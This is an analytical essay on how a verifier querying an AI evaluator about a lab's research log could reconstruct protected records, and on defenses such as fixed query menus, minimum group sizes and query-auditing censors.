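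Even if *X* is fixed, a verifier can extract information by varying another part of the question. For example, the verifier might be free to choose the date in the query "Have the lab's training runs since this date used more than 10²⁶ operations in total?" Nine questions are enough to find the day in the past year at which the answer changes, which reveals the lab's average rate of training since then. The same method works with any quantity that grows steadily along a scale the verifier controls, such as the number of projects or the size of a team.

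### Finding the records that mention a topic

The verifier may also ask, "Does any record in this set mention *Y*?" This question is obviously useful if *Y* is a forbidden kind of research, and the agreement can't easily exempt small experiments from it. Scher notes, from Barnett's data, that labs developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the capacity of eight H100 chips.

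Statisticians call this kind of search *group testing*. It is used, for example, to find a few infected people by testing pooled blood samples, since a negative result clears everyone in the pool. If exactly one of the lab's 10,000 records mentions long-term memory, the verifier can find it in at most 14 questions by repeatedly halving the set.

If there are several such records, the verifier can repeat the search for each. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) guarantees that this finds *d* records among *n* in at most *d*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ questions, or 140 for ten records among 10,000. The early questions cover large sets that almost certainly contain at least one of the ten, so their answers are predictable and reveal little. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) describes how starting with smaller sets reduces the total to *d* log₂(*n*/*d*) plus a term proportional to *d*.

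A simple version works as follows.

1. Divide the 10,000 records into ten groups of 1,000.
2. Ask whether any record in the first group mentions the topic. If the answer is no, move on to the next group.
3. If it is yes, halve the group repeatedly to find one such record, which takes at most ten more questions.
4. Set that record aside and ask about the rest of the group again.

Finding each of the ten records takes at most 11 questions, and each group takes one final question that is answered no, for a total of at most 120. The formula without its extra term gives about 100, which is slightly too low. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten records from 10,000, so any plan that always succeeds needs at least 112 questions in the worst case. Asking about every record separately would take 10,000 questions.

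Unless the lab delayed or batched its fingerprints, the verifier can tell from the positions of those ten records in which weeks the lab worked on long-term memory. Ten records spread over a year suggest a side project, whereas ten in one month suggest a new priority.

The verifier can also keep the records fixed and search over topics, starting with Barnett's list of 36 innovations. If it knows that the lab uses exactly five of them, there are 376,992 possible selections, so questions such as "Does any record use one of these seven techniques?" could in principle identify the five in as few as 19 questions. If the lab uses 20 of the 36, even the best plan needs at least 33 questions, so the verifier might as well ask about each of the 36 separately. Group testing helps most when the answer for most items is no, so it suits a verifier looking for a few unusual projects better than one listing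 everything a lab does.

One possible defense is to limit how many records a question may cover. *On the Rényi-Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (2021) studies a guessing game with such a limit. If each question may cover at most 100 of the 10,000 records, a verifier searching for a single record may hear "no" 98 times before asking about the right hundred, and may need up to 106 questions in total instead of 14. But an honest verifier who only wants to know whether any record breaks the rules needs 100 questions instead of one. The limit is therefore a poor defense, because it multiplies the questions needed for an honest check by 100 and those needed to find one record by less than eight.

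### What a fixed menu changes

The verifier can move thresholds and regroup records because it writes new questions as it goes. A fixed query menu prevents this. If the parties agree on *m* yes-or-no questions before anyone opens the records, the answers can separate the records' possible contents into at most 2ᵐ classes. After asking all *m*, the verifier can't learn more by repeating them, provided the records don't change and the evaluator answers each question the same way every time.

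The difference is large for a threshold search. The ten-question search for the size of a training run relies on 1,023 possible thresholds, though the verifier uses only ten in any one search. A menu of ten thresholds for the same quantity can distinguish only 11 ranges, which reveals at most about 3.5 bits.

A fixed menu of questions can still reveal the lab's design. The verifier could assign a binary number to each of the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201 and propose 14 fixed questions, each asking for one digit of the number assigned to the lab's design. The answers would identify the design without follow-up questions. A prover would presumably notice such an obvious scheme, but even ten plain questions about design choices can sort architectures into as many as 1,024 classes. Each question may look reasonable alone, so the prover has to examine what the whole menu reveals.

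Banning unusual questions doesn't help much either. With *n* candidates there are 2ⁿ possible groups to ask about, or about 10³⁰ for 100 candidates, but the verifier needs very few of them. *Twenty (simple) questions* shows that if the verifier numbers the candidates, it can keep the average number of questions at *H* + 1 or below, whatever the probabilities, using only the forms "Is it number *c*?" and "Does it come before number *c*?" For 100 candidates, that is a list of about 200 questions. Achieving the exact optimum for every set of probabilities takes a list of roughly 1.25ⁿ questions, or about five billion for 100 candidates. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, worked out the smallest possible size of that list for every *n*, apart from slower-growing factors. With the list of 200, the verifier needs at most one more question on average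 than the optimum, so only a much shorter list would offer real protection.

The parties also have to count every question that a menu entry allows. In "Does any record in this set mention *Y*?", each choice of set and topic makes a separate question. With 10,000 records and one topic, there are 2^10,000 possible sets. A menu limits the search only if the parties fix the sets and topics beforehand, or at least restrict them to a short list.

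Even a properly fixed menu can reveal new information when the records change. Asking the same ten questions about each new week's records can yield up to ten new bits a week, or 520 a year. The yield is usually far lower because one week tends to resemble the last, but the changes can reveal a trend. Suppose the menu asks every week whether any run used more than 10²⁵ operations and whether any used more than 10²⁶. The first answer becomes yes in week 10, and the second in week 62. The verifier has learned, without choosing either threshold, that the lab's largest runs grew about tenfold in a year. But it can't speed this up or direct the questions at what it has just found.

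A short menu therefore gives decent protection to an architecture that changes perhaps once or twice a year. It protects the pace of research much less, because the pace can be measured again every week.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the evaluator always answers correctly. An AI that reads thousands of code files and experiment logs will sometimes be wrong. Its mistakes make the verifier's search longer but usually don't stop it, so they protect the prover less than it might hope.

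The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam separately posed the problem as a game, in which one player searches for a secret by asking yes-or-no questions and the other sometimes lies. In the best-known version the number of lies has a limit. Suppose at most one of *q* answers is wrong. Each candidate can then produce *q* + 1 histories, one without an error and one for each place where the error could occur. To be sure of the secret, the verifier needs the histories of different candidates never to coincide, so with *N* candidates

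*N*(*q* + 1) ≤ 2*^q*

Identifying one of the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201 takes at least 14 yes-or-no questions if every answer is right, 19 if up to one answer may be wrong, 22 with up to two wrong answers, and 26 with up to three. Good strategies can reach these lower bounds in many cases. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) shows that, for up to three wrong answers and a large enough range of numbers, the searcher can match the bound with questions that each combine at most four intervals.

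A limit on the number of errors isn't very realistic for an AI evaluator, which is more likely to err at some rate. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 − *e* log₂(1/*e*) − (1 − *e*) log₂(1/(1 − *e*))

bits. That is 0.92 bits at an error rate of 1%, 0.53 at 10% and 0.19 at 25%. Finding the 12.1-bit architecture would take an average of at least 13, 23 and 64 questions respectively. The verifier would need somewhat more to be nearly certain of the result. Only an evaluator that was wrong half the time would reveal nothing, and its answers would be useless for checking compliance too.

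Errors may also be more common in one direction. *On an enhancement of RNA probing data using Information Theory* (2019), which applies the Rényi-Ulam game to finding the structure of RNA molecules, uses separate rates for false yeses and false noes. An evaluator searching a large archive seems more likely to overlook a record than to invent one. Suppose it wrongly answers no to 20% of the questions whose answer is yes, but never gives a false yes. The verifier can then trust every yes and needs to double-check only the noes. Each answer can carry up to 0.62 bits, compared with 0.28 if it were wrong 20% of the time in both directions.

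Between Rowstron's two runs, 18 of 63 verdicts changed, which gives a rough idea of how often a real evaluator errs. If the errors in the two runs were independent and equally common, each run got about 17% of its verdicts wrong. At that rate, an answer carries about a third of a bit, and the architecture search would need at least 36 questions on average. This estimate is crude because each verdict combined the answers to several smaller questions.

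For searches like those above, the error rate may be much lower. In an audit of the system's own code, Rowstron also asked six simple factual questions, including whether any Python file imported the Flask package. All six answers were correct, and each took between 16 seconds and about two minutes. The Flask question, which has the same form as "Does any record mention *Y*?", took 42 seconds. At that speed, the 120 questions that locate ten records among 10,000 would take less than an hour and a half. Honest compliance checks depend more on judgment, where the evaluator was least consistent, so errors could disrupt those checks more than they disrupt a search for secrets.

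Inconsistent answers also undo part of the protection of a fixed menu. If the evaluator can answer the same question differently on another try, the verifier can repeat the question and take the majority answer. It can also learn from the split, since five yeses and five noes suggest that the lab's work lies close to the boundary, which a single answer could not show. The evaluator can prevent this by storing its first answer and returning it whenever the same question comes up about the same records. This is easy with a fixed menu. Without one, the verifier can reword the question, and the evaluator has to decide whether it has already answered it.

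## Rebuilding individual records from answers about groups

A lab can't protect its research log just by refusing any question that covers only a few records. This rule would block the last steps of the halving searches in the previous section, which end with questions about a single record. But many designers of statistical databases relied on it in the 1970s, and it didn't protect their records.

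### Adding one record to a group

Suppose every question must cover at least 100 of the lab's 10,000 records, and the verifier wants to know whether record 6,210 mentions long-term memory. It picks 100 other records at random and asks whether any of them mentions the topic. If only ten records in the whole log do, the answer will be no about nine times in ten. After a no, the verifier repeats the question with record 6,210 added to the group. A yes then means that record 6,210 mentions the topic. The verifier can use the same 100 records to test every other record in the log with one question each, so the minimum size adds only a question or two in total.

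This shortcut fails for a common topic, because nearly every group of 100 will contain a match. But if the evaluator reports counts, the verifier can ask how many of last month's records used synthetic data, ask again with record 6,210 left out, and subtract. This is a *differencing attack*. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone who knows the singer Billy Joel's client number at a bank counts the loans with a certain status among a range of clients, with and without that number, to learn whether his loan has that status.

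The verifier may be able to learn about a single record by repeating the same question. In *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing*, Boyd, Sastry and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives people only a yes or no on whether the details they have shared online fit fewer than a set number of other people. They point out that if the records change between two identical questions, the two answers can show that the change moved the count across the threshold. For example, if the lab adds a single record to its log and the answer to "Do at least 50 records use synthetic data?" changes from no to yes, the new record must have used synthetic data.

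### Trackers

The parties could forbid the verifier from listing records and let it describe groups only by general characteristics, such as the week, the team or the type of job. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that such descriptions are enough to work out individual records. They studied databases that answer a question only if the group contains at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* of the *n* records. Without the upper limit, an attacker who knew the total for everyone could find one person's value by subtracting the answer for everyone else.

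One of their examples is a fictional college with 12 employees, whose database answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database does not give the total salary for that group. But it does report that the women together earn $90,000 and that the women who are not computer science professors together earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The group that the attacker subtracts, here the other women, is called a *tracker*.

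That attack needs a new tracker for each person. A *general tracker* works for everyone in the database, and any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. If *T* is the tracker, *C* is the forbidden group and *q* is the answer to a question about a group, then for a small *C*

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*)

The formula works because the groups "*C* or *T*" and "*C* or not *T*" together include each record in *C* twice and every other record once. Subtracting the total for all records therefore leaves the total for *C*.

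In the running example, let the limits be 100 and 9,900 records, and let the tracker be the 5,000 records from the first half of the year. The verifier wants to know whether the only job that a certain team ran on a certain night in March mentions long-term memory. It gets these counts of records that mention the topic:

- first half of the year: 6
- second half: 4
- first half, or that job: 6
- second half, or that job: 5

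Since 6 + 5 − 6 − 4 = 1, the job mentions it, even though every question covered at least 5,000 records. The verifier can reuse the counts for the two halves, so each new target takes two more counts, or up to four if the verifier doesn't know whether the forbidden group is too small or too large.

Raising the minimum size *k* doesn't help much. General trackers can exist until *k* exceeds a quarter of the database, which is 2,500 records here, and a related method with two trackers works up to a third. A much smaller minimum would interfere with honest checks. If the 10,000 records cover a year, an average week has about 192, so a minimum of 200 would block most questions about a single week.

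Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the database contains at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable kinds of record and *n* is at least 4*k*. They also cite a result by Jan Schlörer that, if all values of each characteristic are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing. Denning and colleagues conclude that no system can give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and also keep individual records completely secret.

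One proposed remedy is to divide the records into fixed blocks and allow questions only about whole blocks. Subtracting one answer from another can then isolate a block but never a single record. For a research log, this seems more promising than setting a minimum group size, though the verifier would be unable to ask about any group that includes only part of a block.

### Reconstruction from inexact answers

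Trackers depend on exact answers. If each count may be off by five, the verifier learns very little from a difference of one. But Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim found in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) that small errors offer no protection against someone who asks enough questions.

The model has *n* records, each with one secret bit, such as whether a training run used synthetic data. The attacker can tell the records apart but doesn't know the bits. It chooses groups of records and receives the number of ones in each group, with an error of at most *E*. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) state the two main results slightly more generally in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, and stress that the questions never have to name a record. A condition such as "jobs that ran on Tuesday and used a certain chip" can select a group, provided the verifier knows which records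 meet it.

Suppose first that the attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for an assignment of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true bits fit. Dinur and Nissim proved that every assignment that fits is wrong about at most 4*E* records.

To see why, suppose an assignment is wrong about more than 4*E* records. Each mistake is either a one that should be a zero or a zero that should be a one, so at least one kind of mistake affects more than 2*E* records. The attacker asked about every group, including the group of exactly those records, where the assignment's count differs from the true count by more than 2*E*. The true count is within *E* of the answer, so the assignment's count is more than *E* away from it, and the assignment doesn't fit.

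With 400 records and an error of up to 20, or 5%, the attacker gets at least 320 bits right. However, 400 records can form about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ groups, so nobody could carry out this attack.

Dinur and Nissim's practical attack uses random groups, and the number of groups it needs grows only in proportion to *n*. But it requires the errors in the answers to be well below √*n*, which is 20 for 400 records and 100 for 10,000. If those errors are at most *E*, the attack gets at most a constant times *E*² bits wrong.

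The square root arises because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose an assignment is wrong about 100 of the 400 records, with 50 mistakes in each direction, which is the hardest case to detect. A random group contains about 25 mistakes of each kind. These nearly cancel, so the assignment typically miscounts the group by about five, which is half the square root of 100. Among a few hundred random groups, several will show a miscount of ten or more. If the answers are accurate to within four, any one of those groups rules the assignment out. The full proof shows that enough random groups will almost certainly rule out every badly wrong assignment.

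The attacker can't check all 2⁴⁰⁰ assignments either, so it lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1. It then finds values that fit the answers using *linear programming*, a standard method for solving large systems of linear constraints, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. Later versions of the attack still succeed efficiently if up to a quarter of the answers are badly wrong.

Larger errors can stop this attack without making the records safe. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes a system that secretly picks half the records at random, answers every question from that half alone, and doubles the counts. An attacker can't get much more than 75% of the bits right, because it has to guess those in the unused half. Yet the system may reveal everything about the half it uses. Researchers later developed differential privacy partly because preventing reconstruction does not protect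 every record.

Only some families of questions allow reconstruction when the errors are close to √*n*. Counts that sort the records into separate bins, or that count the records before each of several dates, can be made private with much smaller errors. An agreement that fixes the groups in advance can choose such counts and so allow more accurate answers.

### How many answers it takes

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, measured how quickly reconstruction works. They write for statistical offices that test artificial data against a protected sample of real records. In their experiment, an analyst knows which 400 records are in the sample and tries to find a hidden yes-or-no label for each. For every question, a random rule gives each record a plus or minus sign, and the system reports the average of the signed labels. If the analyst knows the total number of yes labels, this average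 gives exactly the same information as a count of the yes labels among the plus records.

The analyst first used least squares, which looks for the labels with the smallest total squared mismatch with the answers. With 40 exact answers, it got 64% of the labels right on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. With 200 answers, it got 84% right but never all of them. It recovered all 400 labels in half the runs with 360 answers and in every run with 400 answers.

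A linear program that also used the known range of the labels needed far fewer answers. It recovered all the labels in at least 90% of runs with 220 answers (0.55*n*) and in every run with 240 (0.6*n*). Other attacks may need even fewer. If the labels are random, each exact answer carries about 5.4 bits, so the minimum is about 75 answers. A prover therefore can't set a safe limit by testing the best attack it knows.

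Opoku and Banahene then made the answers less precise by rounding them and adding noise. In a sample of 400, changing one label moves the average by 0.005, so the size of the rounding steps and noise can be expressed as a number of records.

| Answers the analyst receives | Recovery of all 400 labels |
|---|---|
| Exact | reliable with 220 to 240 answers |
| Rounded to the nearest 3 records | reliable with about 280 |
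| Rounded to the nearest 10 records | at most 1 run in 20, with up to 480 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 records | at most 1 run in 20, with up to 480 |

Rounding each answer to the nearest multiple of three changes it by at most one, which barely slows the attack. Rounding to the nearest multiple of ten can change it by up to five and cuts the information in each answer from 5.4 bits to about two.

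Opoku and Banahene conclude that a sample's protection depends on how much information the answers carry, or "their precision times their number", and not on the number of questions alone. They recommend treating a sample as used up after about *n*/2 answers at full precision. The earlier cap of *k* log₂ *A* bits is also a product of number and precision.

The table counts only perfect recoveries and stops at 480 answers. With more answers, an analyst can overcome a good deal of noise, provided each answer gets fresh noise. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) simulated such an attack on a database of 100 records. The noise had a standard deviation of four records, which is heavy for such a small database. The attack got 95% of the bits right with about 1,150 counts and 99% with about 2,050.

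The choice of groups also affects how much an attacker can reconstruct. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) considers systems in which a fixed privacy budget requires more noise in each answer as the number of answers grows. Reconstruction then depends on how much each new group adds to earlier groups.

### The attack on Diffix

Cohen and Nissim had already tried the attack on a commercial product. Diffix, made by the startup Aircloak, sat between an analyst and a sensitive database and answered an unlimited number of counting questions. It added noise to each count, withheld very small ones, and restricted the query language. To stop analysts from averaging the noise away, it gave repeated questions the same noise. It also added more noise for every condition in a question, so specifying a random group by listing its members made the count much noisier.

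Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks on Diffix. Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. To select groups without listing clients, they had Diffix multiply each client number by a prime, raise the product to a fractional power, and test one digit of the result. The digits behaved almost like random numbers, so one short condition could select an almost random group. Varying the prime, the power, the digit and the test gave them 3,500 groups.

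They ran the attack on four ranges of client numbers containing 455 loans in total. Although the noise had a standard deviation of four, the linear program classified every loan correctly.

Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals, such as the client number. In the company's 2020 bounty program, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban using a table of taxi rides. The latitude of a pickup didn't count as an identifying column, partly because many rows recorded it as zero. But within a suitable selection of about 450 rides, every latitude was different, and the last four decimal places were practically random. They worked out with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by card or in cash. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* reports that Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions, which blocked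 this method but not necessarily others.

Finding such attacks no longer takes an expert. *QuerySnout* (2022) searches for them automatically, and its attacks on Diffix and another deployed system, TableBuilder, matched or outperformed the ones experts had designed. *QueryCheetah* (2024) made the search 18 times faster and found ways around defenses Aircloak had added in response to earlier attacks. A later version of the product, which *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes, goes beyond banning particular functions by not letting analysts specify whom a count includes.

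Aircloak learned of both reconstruction attacks from researchers it had invited to look for them. But a foreign verifier that discovered a similar weakness in a compliance system would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

### From counts to yes-or-no answers

The evaluator in the running example doesn't report counts, but a verifier that can choose thresholds can find a count by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, just as it can find the size of a training run. For a group of 400 records, it needs at most nine questions such as "Do more than 200 of these records use synthetic data?" to find the exact number. In general, finding a count over *n* records takes about log₂ *n* questions.

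The 240 counts that reliably exposed Opoku and Banahene's 400 labels would therefore take at most 2,160 yes-or-no questions, plus nine for the total. At 42 seconds per question, as in Rowstron's Flask example, the whole attack would take about 25 hours.

Under the earlier cap, learning 400 random bits takes at least 400 yes-or-no answers, and a verifier that could ask about single records would need no more than that. Banning such questions, so that the verifier has to ask about counts instead, makes the attack about five times as long. This hinders the attack significantly if the number of questions is tightly limited, but not much otherwise.

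Fixing the threshold prevents this way of counting. Boyd and colleagues fix it for this reason, though they would allow a short list of preset thresholds. But a verifier that can still choose the groups can rebuild individual records without the counts. Suppose the only permitted question is "Do at least 50 records in this group use synthetic data?", the minimum group size is 100, and 3,000 of the lab's 10,000 records match. The attack has three steps.

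1. Put the records in any order, and find by halving the shortest stretch from the beginning that gets a yes. This takes at most 14 questions. The stretch will usually contain about 167 records, exactly 50 of which match, including the last.
2. Remove the last record, which leaves 49 matches. Add any record from outside the stretch and ask again. The answer is yes only if the added record matches.
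3. To test a record inside the stretch, restore the last record and take out the one in question. The answer turns to no only if that record matches.

Each record costs one question, as if the ban on single records did not exist.

The attack works only if the log contains at least 50 matching records. If there are fewer, the answer is no for every group, and the verifier learns only that the total is below 50. A threshold set at the legal limit therefore protects a compliant lab however the verifier chooses its groups, as long as the limit applies to the log as a whole. But a lab that exceeds the limit, even by one record, exposes all its records to this attack.

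## Refusing questions that would reveal a protected fact

Most of the questions in the attacks above look harmless one at a time. *Query auditing* checks each new question against the whole answer history and withholds the answer if the combination would reveal something the prover wants to protect. The evaluator works out the answer, and a separate program decides whether to release it. Researchers in one branch of the field call this program the *censor*.

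### Keeping a list of possibilities

Suppose a lab has three projects, A, B and C, and the prover wants to hide that C uses training technique X. The censor starts with a list of every combination the verifier can't rule out. Each project either uses X or doesn't, so the list has eight entries. The censor then handles each question in four steps.

1. It gets the true answer from the evaluator.
2. It finds the entries on the list that fit this answer.
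3. If C uses X in all of those entries, it refuses to answer.
4. Otherwise it releases the answer and deletes the entries that don't fit.

The verifier first asks, "Does A, B or C use X?" The answer is yes, which rules out only the entry where nobody uses X. C uses X in four of the seven remaining entries. The verifier then asks, "Does A or B use X?" A yes would leave six entries, and C would use X in three of them, so the censor can release it. A no would leave only the entry where C alone uses X, so the censor has to withhold it.

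The prover in this example needs to hide that C uses X only if it does, and doesn't mind if the verifier learns that it does *not*. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, call a fact that needs protection only if it is true a *potential secret*. Their example is a job applicant's cancer diagnosis, where the database is allowed to reveal that an applicant is healthy. For other facts, such as whether a data center does military work, a state may want to hide the answer either way. The censor then has to withhold more, including a "no" to the verifier's first question.

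### The cost of checking

With 10,000 records instead of three projects, the list would have 2^10,000 entries, so a practical censor stores only the questions and answers and works out what they imply.

The censor can easily check whether the answers prove that a particular record uses X if every question has the form "Does any record in this set use X?" A no clears every record in the set. The censor removes the cleared records from each set that received a yes. If only one record is left in one of these sets, that record must use X. If each set still has more than one record, the answers don't prove that any particular record uses X. The check takes one pass through the history.

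Counts are much harder to check. In *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) studied databases in which each record has a hidden yes-or-no attribute and each answer gives the number of yeses in a group of records. They proved that deciding whether the answers reveal at least one record's attribute is coNP-complete. So no method can be fast in every case unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

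In *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended this result to other kinds of question. They proved that, for yes-or-no attributes, every family of questions either has a fast auditing method or is coNP-complete to audit. Auditing is easy if every question asks whether *any* record in a set uses X, or if every question asks whether *all* of them do, but it is hard if the two kinds are mixed.

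The mixture is hard because it can express logic puzzles with two kinds of condition, "at least one of these three statements is true" and "at least one of these three statements is false". Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard hard problem. To encode a puzzle, we use one record for each statement and add two more, V, which uses X, and W, which doesn't. The verifier then asks the following questions.

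- Does either V or W use X? Do both? The answers, yes and no, show that exactly one of them does.
- For each condition of the first kind, does any of the three records or V use X? The answer is always yes, because V does.
- For each condition of the second kind, do all of the three records and W use X? The answer is always no, because W doesn't.

If W were the one that used X, the other records would have to satisfy every condition of the puzzle by themselves. So the answers prove that V uses X if the puzzle has no solution, and otherwise leave open whether V or W does. To protect V, a censor would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

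A verifier that can change the threshold can ask whether any of four items use X ("Does at least one use X?") or whether all of them do ("Do at least four use X?").

A secret may also have more than two possible values, such as which of four attention mechanisms a model uses. The prover might want the censor to refuse once only two values remain. Jonsson and Krokhin found that this stricter rule can be harder to enforce. For some families of questions, a program can quickly check whether the answers leave only one value, but checking whether they leave at most two is coNP-complete.

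These results concern the worst case. Many real histories would probably be easy to check, and a censor that runs out of time can refuse to answer. But then a verifier may be refused answers only because its questions took too long to check.

### What a refusal gives away

A more serious flaw is that the censor in the example refuses "Does A or B use X?" only when the true answer is no. A verifier who knows how the censor works can conclude from the refusal that neither A nor B uses X, so C must.

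In *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi points out that earlier researchers had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of the censors they proposed to expose a large fraction of a database's records.

Suppose the evaluator reports counts, and the prover wants to hide whether each record uses X. The verifier asks how many of records 1 and 2 use it. An answer of zero or two would reveal the status of both records, so the censor refuses. An answer of one wouldn't reveal which record uses X, so the censor releases it. The verifier can therefore infer that the two records match if the censor refuses and differ if it answers. The verifier then asks the same question about records 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. After 9,999 questions, only two patterns are possible for the 10,000 records: the true one and its opposite, with every yes and no swapped. If the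 verifier knows even roughly whether X is common or rare, it can usually tell which pattern is right.

### Deciding without the true answer

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a fix in *Simulatable Auditing*. Their censor decides whether to refuse without looking at the records or the true answer. It refuses if any answer consistent with the history would reveal a protected fact. Anyone with the history and the censor's rules can predict the refusal, so the refusal itself reveals nothing. In the example, the censor refuses "Does A or B use X?" whether the true answer is yes or no.

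Predictable refusals also lower the cap on leakage. The possibility of a refusal raises the cap for one yes-or-no question a week from 52 bits a year to about 82. If the verifier can predict every refusal, the cap is 52 bits minus one for each question refused.

Refusing such questions withholds some harmless answers. If A or B does use X, a yes would have been safe, but the verifier doesn't get it. Which answers are withheld also depends on the order of the questions. Suppose that after learning that at least one of the three projects uses X, the verifier asks about A alone. Either answer is safe, and the evaluator says no. The censor must now refuse the same question about B, even though the prover never asked to protect B, because a second no would reveal that C uses X.

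*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead uses a censor that works out everything a refusal reveals and takes this into account when auditing later questions, just as it does with an answer. This censor doesn't have to ignore the true answer, so it may avoid some unnecessary refusals. But it has to solve a series of optimization problems, so the checking again requires more computation.

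### Refusing or lying

Logicians have studied the same problem under the name *controlled query evaluation*, mostly for databases that answer yes-or-no questions. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet (1983) considered refusing to answer in *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995) considered lying in *Foundations of Secure Deductive Databases*.

The theory defines a censor as safe if, for every protected fact, the verifier can imagine a different set of records in which the fact is false and which would have produced exactly the same replies, including the refusals. The standard refusing censor, which Biskup and Weibert describe, meets this definition in the same way as simulatable auditing, by testing what the verifier could infer from a yes and from a no and refusing if either would reveal a protected fact.

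The table compares four rules for handling the question "Does A or B use X?" after the verifier has learned that at least one of A, B and C uses X.

| Censor's rule | Reply if A or B uses X | Reply if neither does | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | yes | no | after a no, C uses X |
| Refuse only harmful answers | yes | refusal | after a refusal, C uses X |
| Refuse if any possible answer is harmful | refusal | refusal | nothing new |
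| Lie when the true answer is harmful | yes | yes | nothing new |

A verifier who knows the lying censor's rule learns nothing from its yes, because the censor gives the same reply whether the true answer is yes or no. Even so, it looks more helpful than the censor that always refuses, because its yes is often true.

A lying censor may also have to lie before the verifier asks about a protected fact directly. Suppose the prover protects two true facts, that C uses X and that D uses X. A refusing censor can truthfully confirm that C or D uses X, and then refuse the separate questions about each. If a lying censor confirms that C or D uses X, it must still deny that C uses X when asked. When the verifier then asks about D, the censor must either admit the second secret or contradict its first answer. To avoid this, it has to lie at the start and say that neither project uses X.

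Neither method is always better when the verifier knows which facts are secret. In the table, the lying censor gives a true answer where the cautious one refuses, but in the example with two secrets, the refusing censor gives a true answer where the other has to lie. A censor that can do both may give more useful answers than one that can only refuse or only lie. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that when users don't know what the system is hiding, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while providing more useful answers.

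Some evaluators, including Rowstron's, can reply "Unsure", and this reply can also leak information. For example, if the lab removes the descriptions of its military jobs from its log and the evaluator replies "Unsure" about a job's purpose, the verifier may conclude that the job was military. Biskup and Weibert designed a refusing censor for databases with such gaps. In three situations, it must refuse even though the true reply would not directly reveal a secret, because otherwise its other refusals would reveal too much. They show that any safe refusing censor of this kind needs at least three such situations.

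### Stopping before the verifier is sure

All these censors only prevent the verifier from becoming certain of a protected fact. That protection can be very weak, as a variation on the attack with counts shows. A simulatable censor would refuse to say how many of records 1 and 2 use X, but the verifier can ask instead, "Are records 1 and 2 the same in this respect?" Neither answer reveals whether either record uses X, so the censor allows the question. After 9,999 such questions, the verifier again has only two patterns left. The verifier then probably knows the whole log, even though the censor has followed its rule every time.

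Kenthapadi's thesis therefore also includes simulatable censors that guard against partial compromise, defined in terms of probability. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011) developed a similar idea in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-Based Security Policies*. Their system keeps an estimate of how likely the person asking thinks each possible value of the secret is. It refuses a question if any possible answer would raise the probability of some value above a set threshold.

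In one example, an advertiser asks whether a user's birthday falls within the next seven days, and the answer is no. The next day the advertiser asks again. The new period includes only one day that the first answer did not rule out, so a yes would reveal the exact date. The system refuses the question, even if the birthday is months away.

Tracking every possible value separately would often take too long, so the system groups values into geometric shapes and calculates bounds on their probabilities. If its assumptions about the advertiser's initial beliefs are right, it can only err by overestimating what the advertiser knows, which causes unnecessary refusals rather than leaks. In the experiments, the prototype handled several useful kinds of query efficiently. Simpler shapes made it much faster, with little or no loss of precision.

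*ANOSY*, by Guria, Vazou and colleagues (2022), is designed for yes-or-no questions about secrets made up of whole numbers, such as the coordinates of a person's location. It tracks which values are still possible and can refuse a question if either answer would leave too few. A computer checks the proof that its estimates of the possible values are correct. The prototype allowed up to 14 questions before one violated the policy.

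That number depends on the size of the secret and on how many values have to remain, so it doesn't carry over directly to an AI lab. But it would be a tight limit for an inspection, since even the shortest of Rowstron's code audits used 23 questions. A few coordinates are also much easier to track than everything a research log might contain. A censor for a lab would probably have to track a short list of protected facts and ignore the rest, so it could miss combinations nobody had thought of.

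### Refusals as grounds for suspicion

A refusal looks like concealment to a foreign verifier. Simulatable auditing lets the prover answer this suspicion, because the censor decides what to refuse without using the records. Both sides can run their own copies of the censor and check that they agree on every refusal. The verifier can then confirm that the censor would have refused the question whatever the lab was doing.

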